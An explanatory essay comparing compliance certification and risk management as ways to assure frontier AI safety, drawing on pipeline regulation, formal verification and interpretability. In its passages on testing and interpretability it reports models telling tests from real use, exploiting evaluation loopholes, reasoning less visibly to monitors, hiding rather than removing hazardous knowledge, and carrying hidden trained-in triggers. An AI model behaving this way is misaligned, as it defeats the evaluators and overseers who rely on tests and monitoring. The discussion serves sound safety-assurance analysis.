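# Certifying Compliance or Managing Risk: Two Approaches to Safety Assurance for Frontier AI

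## What is the difference between certifying compliance and managing risk?

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so that people who did not build it have good reason to rely on it. Engineers and regulators have done this for decades with aircraft, pipelines and oil platforms. Governments and AI companies now face the same task with frontier AI. Companies that signed commitments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day.

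In compliance-based assurance, someone writes down in advance the properties that a system or its developer must have, and an assessor checks for them. In risk-management-based assurance, the developer looks for ways its own system could cause harm, makes those harms less likely or less severe, and justifies whatever risk remains.

Managing risk starts with hazards, which are conditions or abilities that could lead to harm, such as a corroding pipe or a model's ability to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Developers respond with safeguards, such as a filter on the model's answers. The risk that remains is called residual risk. It is almost never zero, so managing risk also requires an acceptance criterion, a stated test of whether the residual risk is tolerable.

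Certification belongs to an older and more settled practice called conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets specified requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps. The process starts with a requirement, usually from a published standard. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspecting or auditing the object, and someone uses that evidence to decide whether the object meets the requirement. If it does, someone issues an attestation, a formal statement that the requirement is met, which later checks can keep valid. A manufacturer may attest to its own product. An attestation by an independent third party is a certification, according to the definitions in the American National Standards Institute's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*.

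A certificate covers only what its requirements cover. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, the standard for a coffee pot covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. Even careful testing of the cord can't then show that the pot is electrically safe.

### The two approaches as pure types

Real regimes mix the two approaches, but it helps to see them unmixed first.

| | Certifying compliance | Managing risk |
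|---|---|---|
| What is fixed in advance | The required properties and the test for each | The duty to look for hazards and, ideally, the acceptance criterion |
| Who makes the safety judgment | The rule-writers, about systems in general; the assessor judges only the match | The developer, about this system, perhaps with a reviewer to challenge it |
| What evidence counts | Results of the specified tests, inspections and audits | Anything that bears on the hazards |
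| What a failed check means | The system does not conform and gets no certificate until it does | The risk is higher than the developer thought, and it must respond |

A hypothetical model called Alder is very good at biology, and its developer suspects that it could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen.

Suppose first that a two-year-old rule covers models like Alder. It requires them to refuse at least 98 percent of a set of 1,000 hazardous biology requests, which an accredited laboratory keeps secret, and it requires the developer to run a specified kind of filter on every answer. The laboratory sends Alder the requests and counts 985 refusals. An auditor confirms that the filter is running, and the certifier issues a certificate. Nobody in this process has assessed how much Alder would help an attacker. The rule-writers considered that for models in general when they chose the requests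 and the 98 percent threshold. Had Alder refused only 960 requests, the certifier would have turned it down, and the developer could have retrained it and tried again. The advantages of this approach are that the result means the same thing for every developer, a second laboratory can repeat the test, and the developer's lawyers have little to argue about.

If there is no rule and the developer must manage the risk instead, its staff start by working out who could do what with Alder. They list a novice who wants step-by-step instructions, a trained biologist whose experiment keeps failing, and a thief who copies the model and strips out its safeguards. They test Alder with the safeguards off to see how much it adds to what such people can already do with textbooks and a search engine. Then they switch the safeguards on and pay outside experts to defeat them. According to IISD's *Expert Report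 Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 highlights threat modeling and capability evaluations like these, along with incident reporting, as risk management practices.

If the experts find a phrasing that gets the biologist's questions past the filter, the developer has to revise its estimate of the residual risk and decide whether a further safeguard, such as closer monitoring of accounts, brings the risk back within the acceptance criterion. If nothing does, Alder stays unreleased. The Seoul signatories made a similar promise. Under the fourth commitment, which *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces, companies proceed with a model whose risks reach their thresholds "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The phrase "they assess" leaves the judgment with the company.

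The two approaches can lead to different results when something unexpected happens. Suppose customers connect Alder to software for designing DNA sequences, and the combination can do things that neither could do alone. Alder's certificate remains valid because no requirement covers the combination. A developer managing risk is supposed to notice the new capability, but it may miss it or find reasons to dismiss it, and an outsider then has no fixed standard for judging its reasoning. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how well the people who wrote the rule anticipated problems, while the value of a risk assessment depends on how diligent and candid the developer is about its own product.

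### A grid of regulatory designs

Other dangerous industries have faced this choice for much longer. The US pipeline safety regulator asked a National Academies committee to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" rules, which led to the report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The committee soon had trouble making the comparison because regulators and companies used these labels inconsistently, even for the same rule.

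*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the second chapter of the National Academies' report, replaces the labels with two distinctions. A rule can command a means (an action to take) or an end (a result to reach or avoid). It can also work at the micro level, on one contributor to the problem, or at the macro level, on the problem as a whole. Pipeline rules include examples of all four combinations.

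| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fit cathodic protection, a low-voltage current that keeps steel pipe from corroding | Keep the operating pressure below a maximum that a formula determines |
| Macro | Run a management program to find, rank and control threats to the pipeline | Pay for the damage if oil spills |

The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a later chapter, gives practical reasons for using different designs on one pipeline. Engineers understand external corrosion well, and one remedy works almost everywhere, so the regulator orders that remedy. Safe pressure depends on the grade of steel, the thickness of the wall and the method of fabrication, so the regulator sets the limit and lets the designer trade one choice against another. Damage from digging is harder to address because it depends on who lives, farms and builds near each stretch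 of pipe. The regulator therefore requires a call-before-you-dig system everywhere and also makes each operator write its own prevention program. Liability, in the last cell, gives no instructions and relies on firms' fear of having to pay for the damage they cause. The committee doubted that this is enough by itself, since managers may discount a distant loss and a bankrupt firm cannot pay for a catastrophe.

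The label "performance-based" is misleading because people apply it to two kinds of rule. It ordinarily describes micro-ends rules, which set a measurable result and leave the method open. But the pipeline and offshore regulators also used it for their macro-means rules, which require a management system and set no safety result. The committee guessed that people confuse the two because both leave a firm some freedom. Yet a rule that requires managers to analyze hazards, write plans and review them on a schedule is prescriptive in the plain sense, because the firm may not substitute some other activity.

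The term "prescriptive" is no more reliable. Some people the committee met used it for any rule that gave them little choice in how to comply, including rules about results. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one exhaust limit by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine makers had only one technology that could meet it. The rule set a performance limit, but in practice it had much the same effect as requiring that technology.

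On this grid, compliance-based assurance sits mostly in the top row. Alder's 98 percent refusal rate is a micro-ends requirement, and its filter is a micro-means one. A legal duty to manage risk is macro-means, the cell that scholars call management-based regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and concluded that they can work where firms differ and a regulator has difficulty monitoring what they produce. The National Academies committee similarly saw management-based regulation as a backstop for risks that the regulator does not know about and so cannot target with a specific rule.

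The Seoul promise to keep residual risk below a threshold is harder to classify. It resembles macro-ends regulation because it concerns the ultimate outcome. But liability follows a harm that has already happened, while this kind of threshold depends on a forecast by the company that wants to release the model.

### Why the types nest

The grid also shows why regimes don't fit neatly into two groups. A law can require risk management, and an inspector can then certify that it exists. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a documented risk management system, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses. ANSI lists management systems among the things a third party can certify, alongside products, people and processes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as older standards for quality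 and information security.

The value of such a check depends on how thorough it is. State inspectors enforce the federal rule that local gas distributors must run an "integrity management" program. The federal regulator gave them an 11-page form of about 50 questions, most of them yes-or-no. One question is "Has the operator demonstrated an understanding of its system?" Few operators would probably score a no. For the large interstate gas pipelines, the same regulator wrote its own staff a 132-page manual. Those staff interview people, read records, and verify that the operator has considered how threats interact and has updated its assessment as conditions changed. Both are inspections of risk management, but the short form checks little more than paperwork. The National Academies committee attributed the difference partly to simpler rules for the local distributors and partly to the uneven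 skills and budgets of the state agencies.

Duties about outcomes can become less strict in a similar way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that once a regulator publishes guidance on how to meet such a duty, enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance need only correct any failure for the future. An obligation that looked absolute then becomes closer to due diligence, and the firm has to prove that it followed the guidance.

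Some researchers want to move open-ended duties toward certification. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) objects that no major AI framework quantifies acceptable risk. It proposes that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies, and that developers then demonstrate statistically that they meet it. The worked example is an automatic emergency braking system for cars. Failure is fairly easy to define for braking but much harder to define for a model that people can ask anything, and the paper leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

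### Deepwater Horizon and the "compliance mind-set"

The best-known argument for moving from checklists to risk management comes from offshore oil. In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the rig exploded. Eleven workers died, and an estimated 5 million barrels of oil spilled.

US offshore rules at the time consisted mostly of detailed technical requirements that ran to hundreds of pages. Rules of this kind specify even the color of the lettering on gas warning signs. They suit inspections in which inspectors arrive by helicopter, work through a list of possible violations and usually leave within a few hours.

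Critics said that this had bred a "compliance mind-set", in which operators considered their safety work done once every item on the checklist passed. The approach assumed that the regulator could know most sources of danger and write a remedy for each. But drilling had moved into deeper water with more complicated equipment, and many of the new risks came from the way technology, crews and contractors interacted on a particular rig. The sociologist Charles Perrow had described the general pattern in the 1980s. Small failures happen all the time in complex systems, and occasionally several combine in a way that no single safety device was designed to stop.

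The government responded to the accident with a rule, finalized in October 2010, requiring every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system. Regulators had encouraged such systems since the mid-1990s and in 2006 had proposed making them mandatory. An operator must analyze the hazards of its facilities, write procedures for operating safely and managing changes, train its staff and investigate incidents, but the rule does not require it to have fewer accidents. The detailed technical rules stayed in force. Britain and Norway had gone further after disasters in the 1980s and made management plans central to their regulation. Britain required a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration by the operator that an installation is safe enough.

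The American rule then developed a compliance problem of its own. At first, operators audited their own systems. Officials told the committee that many operators had adopted standardized programs instead of tailoring one to their own operations, and seemed more interested in documenting the program than in using it. People in the industry call this "pencil-whipping". The regulator replaced self-audits with audits by accredited third parties. This was a sensible change, but it meant that a rule intended to move operators beyond checklists now relied on an outside auditor comparing each program with a list of required elements.

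### How thin the evidence is

Nobody knows which design has prevented more disasters. The committee found that claims about the merits of each were too often anecdotal and that systematic research was lacking.

The committee knew of only one study that could support a causal link between management-based rules and better results. Lori Bennear (2007) compared toxic chemical emissions at more than 30,000 US manufacturing plants and estimated that plants in states with such rules had cut theirs by about 30 percent relative to plants elsewhere. After six years the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Plants also emit chemicals routinely and can measure the amount, so the result is a poor guide to whether such rules prevent explosions. For catastrophes, the committee had little evidence beyond an index from Norway's offshore regulator, which suggests that the likelihood of a major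 accident fell by about half over a decade. Major accidents are too rare to check the index against, and even if it is right, no one can say how much of the fall the rules caused.

Part of the difficulty is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose an industry suffers one every 20 years on average, at random, and a reform halves the rate. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe rises from about 61 percent to about 78 percent. A quiet decade is therefore only weak evidence that the reform worked, and a single disaster in the first year would not show that it had failed. The committee warned regulators against both mistakes. Before April 2010, many observers thought that the American offshore rules were working well, and the incident data were consistent with that view.

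## What could be certified about a frontier model?

A certifier needs a claim that is precise enough to check. For Alder, the hypothetical biology model, the claim could concern anything from the arithmetic inside the network to the records its developer keeps. The table below lists possible claims, starting inside the model and working outwards. Its last column ranks them by how likely two competent assessors are to reach the same answer today. This ranking is a judgment, not a measurement.

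| Property | What a certificate would assert | How an assessor would check it | Checkability today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved bound | For every input of a stated kind, the output stays within stated limits | Run a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample | Fifth: no method works at frontier scale |
| Internal mechanism | The network contains, or lacks, a particular mechanism | Trace which parts produce a behavior and switch them off | Fourth: some evidence of presence, none that settles absence |
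| Measured behavior | This version refused at least 98 percent of a fixed set of requests | Send the requests and count | First: a second laboratory can repeat the count |
| Safeguard | The developer encrypts the model's weights and only listed staff can reach them | Inspect settings and logs, and hire people to attempt a theft | Second: presence is easy to confirm, strength is not |
| Developer process | The company assesses risks and acts on the results by a documented procedure | Read records and interview staff | Third: much depends on the auditor |

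A property can rank high and still not be worth certifying, as Alder's refusal count showed. People would most like to see it certified that the model cannot cause serious harm, but that would require a proof, and proofs rank last.

### Proving a bound on behavior

Testing checks a system on a sample of its possible inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the system satisfies a rule for every input in a stated range. A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works.

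The network has one input, *x*, which can be any number from −1 to 1, and two neurons, units that each do a small calculation and pass on the result. The first neuron passes on *x* but replaces negative values with zero. The second does the same with −*x*. The output, *y*, is their sum:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*),  *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*),  *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Trying a thousand values of *x* would turn up no violation, but infinitely many values would remain untried. A verifier proceeds differently:

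1. It bounds each neuron. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
2. It combines the bounds. The sum *y* lies between 0 and 2. That is too loose to prove the property, because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 1 at once, which no single value of *x* can make them do.
3. It splits the range and tries again. When *x* is between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is zero and *y* is at most 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is zero and *y* is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

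If the limit had been 0.9 instead of 1.5, the verifier would have returned a counterexample, such as *x* = 1.

Researchers call the first two steps bound propagation and the third branch and bound. The best tools use tighter bounds, but they still have to split the problem into cases. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most combinations in bulk, but in the worst case they cannot, and the search runs out of time.

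Researchers in neural network verification hold an annual competition, and its organizers still call verification an open problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists networks ranging from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million, the size of an image classifier. The list includes problems that were proposed, whether or not any tool solved them. The listed networks closer to language models are much smaller than the image classifier. Two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have around 70,000 parameters each, and a sentence classifier has about 4,000. The largest open language models have more than a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as the image classifier.

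Frontier models are hard to verify because of their size and because important safety properties are hard to define precisely. In verification contests, a typical property is that an image's label stays the same when each pixel changes by no more than a small fixed amount. Another benchmark covers aircraft collision avoidance, where the network takes only five numbers as input and engineers can state what it should advise in a given region of inputs. Nobody has a comparable way to define "every request for help with a dangerous pathogen" or the set of answers that would count as help.

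Even for small networks, a certifier would have to decide how to handle rounding errors. Verification tools usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Until this year the contest accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues report, the organizers tightened the rule and fixed the exact software versions used for checking. A certificate would need to be similarly specific, because a proof that holds for one version of the arithmetic may fail for another in borderline cases.

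### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs about networks to cover their effects on the world. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three ingredients. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and how its actions change them. A safety specification states what must not happen. A verifier shows that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the system meets the specification. The result may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

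A water tank illustrates the division of labor. Suppose an AI system controls the drain valve of a 100-liter tank. In the world model, water enters at no more than 5 liters a minute, an open valve drains 8 liters a minute, and a sensor reads the level once a minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The controller opens the valve whenever a reading is above 90 liters and otherwise keeps it shut. If the level starts at 90 or below, it can rise to at most 95 before the controller opens the valve, after which it falls. A verifier can turn this reasoning into a proof that the controller meets the specification.

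Now suppose a leaf blocks the drain and the tank overflows. The proof is still correct, because the world model it relied on contained no leaves. The obvious objection to the whole proposal is that a guarantee about a model of the world doesn't rule out harm in the world itself.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, the model should overestimate those effects, so that what actually happens stays within what it allows. Developers can also use several world models, or a probability distribution over them. For the tank, this is ordinary engineering. Someone adds blocked valves to the model, estimates how often valves block, and fits a second drain.

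The same answer is hard to apply to Alder. A specification about pathogens needs a world model that covers who reads Alder's output, what they already know, what equipment they have and where else they could look, and nobody has such a model. A simpler world model could overestimate the danger, for instance by assuming that every reader is a capable attacker who can use any true statement about biology. But then the only system that satisfies the specification is one that refuses to discuss biology at all, even with medical students. Relaxing the assumption makes Alder useful again but weakens the guarantee. According to the proposal, the right level of detail depends on the context in which people use the system. A general-purpose model has no fixed context, so the approach looks much more promising for the tank controller.

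A second objection is that the verifier would have to analyze the network itself, with all the problems of scale just described. This objection has a better reply than the first, because a verifier that can check each action before it takes effect does not need to analyze the whole network. The tank controller could be arbitrarily large and opaque, provided that a small, trusted program blocks any valve command that could lead to an overflow. This works because a valve command has a precise meaning in the world model, so it would not work for a paragraph of advice on cell culture, which has no such meaning.

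Someone must also check the world model. If it is written as equations or code, people can read it and argue about it, which they can't do with a trillion parameters. But a model detailed enough to cover human behavior would probably come from machine learning too, and reviewers would again be unable to read it.

### Do AI-written proofs remove the obstacle?

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote, large machine-checked proofs took teams of specialists years, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI, Claude, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalizing a more modern proof of the same theorem, noted in *FLT* (2026) on the Xena blog that Claude's proof completed a 20-year-old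 list of 100 theorems set as challenges for such checking.

The classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, was formalized in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directing dozens of AI agents needed 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in one published argument and had to use a different one rather than transcribe it. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours, at one-seventh of the length and without a researcher directing them.

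AI is also getting good at building verifiers. Two people using Claude Code took two months to build the verifier that came second in this year's neural network contest. So a safety proof isn't necessarily out of reach just because it would be enormous.

What the agents did not have to do was decide what to prove. Martin and colleagues gave theirs 60 statements, along with the definitions that those statements use and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The final statement fits on one line, and Fermat wrote it down around 1637. Safety has no such line. Three attempts at one for Alder show where the difficulty lies:

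- *No answer contains a phrase from a given list.* A simple filter makes this true and a proof is easy. A paraphrase gets around it.
- *No answer scores above 0.9 on a given hazard classifier.* A filter makes this true as well, by blocking every answer that scores higher. Everything now depends on whether the classifier recognizes dangerous answers, and the proof does not touch that question.
- *No series of answers raises anyone's chance of making a pathogen by more than one in a million.* This is close to what people want. It also needs the world model of readers and laboratories that nobody has.

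More proving power helps with the first two, which were never the hard part, but does little for the third. More agents also cannot prove a false statement. If some odd phrasing gets Alder to answer a dangerous question, there is no proof that Alder always refuses, and a verifier can at most find the phrasing.

Making proofs easier to produce should help more with the ordinary software around a model than with the model itself. For example, "No program outside this list can read the file that holds the weights" is a statement about code, which has a precise meaning. A developer could plausibly prove it, subject to assumptions about the hardware and the people with administrator passwords. Developers might also use AI to draft specifications and world models, but someone would then have to judge whether the draft captures what "safe" means, because Lean cannot check that.

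### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that developers will struggle to rule out harmful behavior as long as they cannot understand a model's internal mechanisms. A certifier could in principle attest that a model has a good mechanism, such as one that recognizes requests about weapons and triggers a refusal, or that it lacks a bad one, such as a hidden trigger that switches those refusals off.

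For years, the parts of a neural network seemed too tangled to inspect individually. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and they began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. An assessor who relied on a sparse autoencoder would be inspecting an approximation of the model rather than the model itself.

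This year several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described with as few neurons as autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron can produce positive or negative values, and the audits counted each side as a "pole." About 90 percent of poles had one main function, another 7 percent or so had two related functions, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the thresholds used.

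Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports a similar conclusion. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" in response to both a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when that neuron fires does not mention John, so an auditor relying on such descriptions would have missed what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but these neurons tend to represent related concepts and so remain readable.

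None of this gives a certifier a reliable list of a model's parts. If researchers could explain 97 percent of the neurons in a model with a million, 30,000 would remain unexplained, and nobody knows how few a hidden trigger would need. Explaining the rest wouldn't be enough, because a model's behavior depends on how its parts combine. Similarly, programmers know what every instruction does and still release programs with bugs they didn't expect.

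The measurements also suit common behavior better than rare behavior. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in an open model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. This is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend mostly on a few strong activations. But the error is an average over ordinary text, so it might barely change whether or not a behavior that appears once in a million prompts survived the removal. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that the field originally aimed to anticipate novel behavior in unexpected situations, and that outsiders do not know whether the new methods carry over to the labs' unpublished architectures.

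Scale may make the job harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, or piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. In one family, the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. The number matters to an assessor because somebody has to explain each neuron.

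Interpretability methods may also explain something that isn't there. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard analyses reported brain activity that predicted social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that their own field has the same problem, because many of its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A certifier should at least ask for a demonstration that the method does not produce a plausible explanation of such a network.

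Interpretability already helps catch false claims about models. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, then cite its poor scores on questions about the subject as evidence that they succeeded. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A certificate of removal based on the test scores would have been wrong. The same techniques helped auditors find hidden behaviors that had been deliberately trained into models. These tools suit investigators better than certifiers because finding a mechanism is good evidence that it exists, while failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is absent.

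The leading laboratories seem to have reached a similar practical conclusion. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work and has moved towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a comparable change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Both teams expect interpretability to be useful, but neither now aims mainly for the complete account of a frontier model that a certificate of absence would need.

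### Measured behavior and safeguards

Laboratories can certify measured behavior today, provided that they claim no more than they tested. Alder's certificate would have to specify the exact version of the weights, the instructions given to the model, the tools it could use and the number of attempts per request, because changing any of these can change the count. Further training produces a different model, to which the old result may not apply. Even from a perfect count, an assessor can learn little about failures that are too rare to show up in the sample.

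Unlike a coffee pot, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Reading a model's written reasoning has been one way to spot this. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of a predecessor. The count of refusals is still just as repeatable, but it is less certain to describe how the model behaves after the test.

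Safeguards outside the model are easier to certify because they are mostly ordinary software and locks. In the experiment with 1,000 agents, each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. An auditor could confirm this from the configuration and the logs. But the auditor would have to test the classifier with harmful commands to learn whether it would have caught one.

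Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Protection against theft can also be certified only in part. An assessor can verify encryption, access lists and limits on how much data may leave the network, using methods that security certifiers have long applied to other systems. The assessor can also hire a team to attempt a theft. If the team fails after six weeks, the assessor can certify that a team with those skills failed in that time, but not that the weights are safe from a government with more people and a year to try, or from an employee on the access list.

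### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A certificate already exists for the way a developer works, which is the property furthest from the model. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to govern its AI work. The organization must define how it assesses AI risks and set criteria for judging them. It must also plan how to treat those risks, assess how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself, and have senior management review the results. An annex lists controls, and the organization must justify any it leaves out.

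An outside auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that staff follow the routines. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. It attests that the required kind of management system exists within a stated scope. The scope matters because a company may certify the division that sells access to a model and leave out the one that trains it.

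The certificate does not mean that any particular model is safe. The standard does not specify a refusal rate, a list of forbidden abilities or a level of acceptable risk. Certification also does not by itself show compliance with the EU AI Act, which relies on separate harmonised standards.

Suppose Alder's developer decides to release the model only if outside experts need more than 40 hours to defeat the filter, and the experts need 45. The auditor can confirm that the company set the criterion beforehand, ran the test and had the right manager sign the decision. If the experts had needed only 30 hours and the company had released Alder anyway, the auditor should record a failure to follow the procedure. But if the auditor thinks 40 hours is far too short, the standard provides no figure to support that objection.

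An auditor could apply the same method to safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will assess severe risks and choose safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Safety frameworks address dangerous abilities much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, so a certificate that a company had followed its framework would be more informative than one for that standard. But most of these commitments are voluntary, and a company can usually rewrite an inconvenient threshold before the next audit.

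## How is the remaining risk judged acceptable?

An auditor who finds Alder's 40-hour rule too lax has no figure to compare it with. Under risk management, the developer normally has to decide how much risk is too much and persuade other people that the model stays within that limit.

### The risk management cycle

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies standard definitions from safety engineering to frontier AI. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Alder's knowledge of virology is a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on who uses it and what happens next.

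Alder's developer would go through these steps:

1. Identify the hazards. Staff list what Alder can do that could lead to harm, such as explaining how to grow a virus.
2. Model the paths to harm. Someone decides to attack, gets stuck in the laboratory, asks Alder, gets past the filter, makes the pathogen and releases it.
3. Estimate how often people would complete the path, and how many others would die.
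4. Remove the hazard if possible. Otherwise add safeguards that block the path at one or more points.
5. Estimate again with the safeguards in place.
6. Compare the result with the acceptance criterion.
7. Monitor the model after release, and return to whichever step new information affects.

The developer should choose the criterion before it sees the estimate. Otherwise it can pick one that Alder happens to meet.

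Removing a hazard is better than guarding against it, but hazards are hard to remove from a language model. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) discusses filtering harmful material out of the training data. Filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But the datasets are so large that developers struggle to ensure they have caught all the harmful material.

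### A worked estimate

Suppose the developer is worried about people who set out to make a dangerous pathogen. All the figures below are invented.

| Input | Central guess | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 200 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Share that Alder would help if it had no safeguards | 5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Extra chance of success from that help | 2% | 0.2% | 20% |
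| Share of helped attempts that the safeguards miss | 5% | 0.5% | 50% |

On the central guesses, Alder without safeguards would help with 10 attempts a year. Its help would raise each attempt's chance of success by 2 percentage points, causing 0.2 additional successful attacks a year, or one every five years. The safeguards block 95 percent of the helped attempts, which leaves 0.01 additional successful attacks a year, or one per century. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, the residual risk is 10 expected deaths a year.

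A tenfold error in any one input changes the answer tenfold, to one attack per decade or one per millennium. If all four inputs are wrong in the same direction, the answer could be as high as 100 attacks a year or as low as one in a million years. That is unlikely, because some of the errors would probably cancel. If each true value has a 90 percent chance of lying within its range, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined answer has about a 90 percent chance of lying between one attack a year and one in 10,000 years.

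The average over all those possibilities is dozens of times higher than the central estimate, because a few very bad combinations outweigh the many harmless ones. A developer that compares its central estimate with a limit therefore applies a much more lenient test than one that compares the average.

Multiplying the inputs can give the wrong answer even when each input is right, because safeguards stop unskilled attackers more easily than skilled ones. If the 5 percent who get through have a 20 percent extra chance of success and the rest have about 1 percent, the average across all attackers is still 2 percent, but the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year, ten times the original estimate.

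The developer also has to count how many people its safeguards stop, rather than how many requests. If a filter stops 95 percent of requests and each try is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40 percent chance of getting an answer. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time in tests of prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards.

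The estimate still helps the developer decide what to do. If outside experts find a phrasing that cuts the share blocked from 95 to 80 percent, the developer can see that the risk has quadrupled and that it should fix the filter first. But no one can calculate whether one attack per century is acceptable.

### Four acceptance criteria

The simplest criterion is a numerical limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative one, which it does not defend: a system is unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. Alder's estimated risk is 100,000 times this limit, and Alder would fail even with all four inputs at their most favorable values. On the central guesses, it would pass only if its safeguards missed no more than about one in two million helped attempts.

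A published limit lets outsiders see when a company relaxes it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company that states no limit still has one, implied by the safeguards it accepts, but outsiders cannot easily examine it. But a published limit may be far more precise than the risk estimate developers compare with it.

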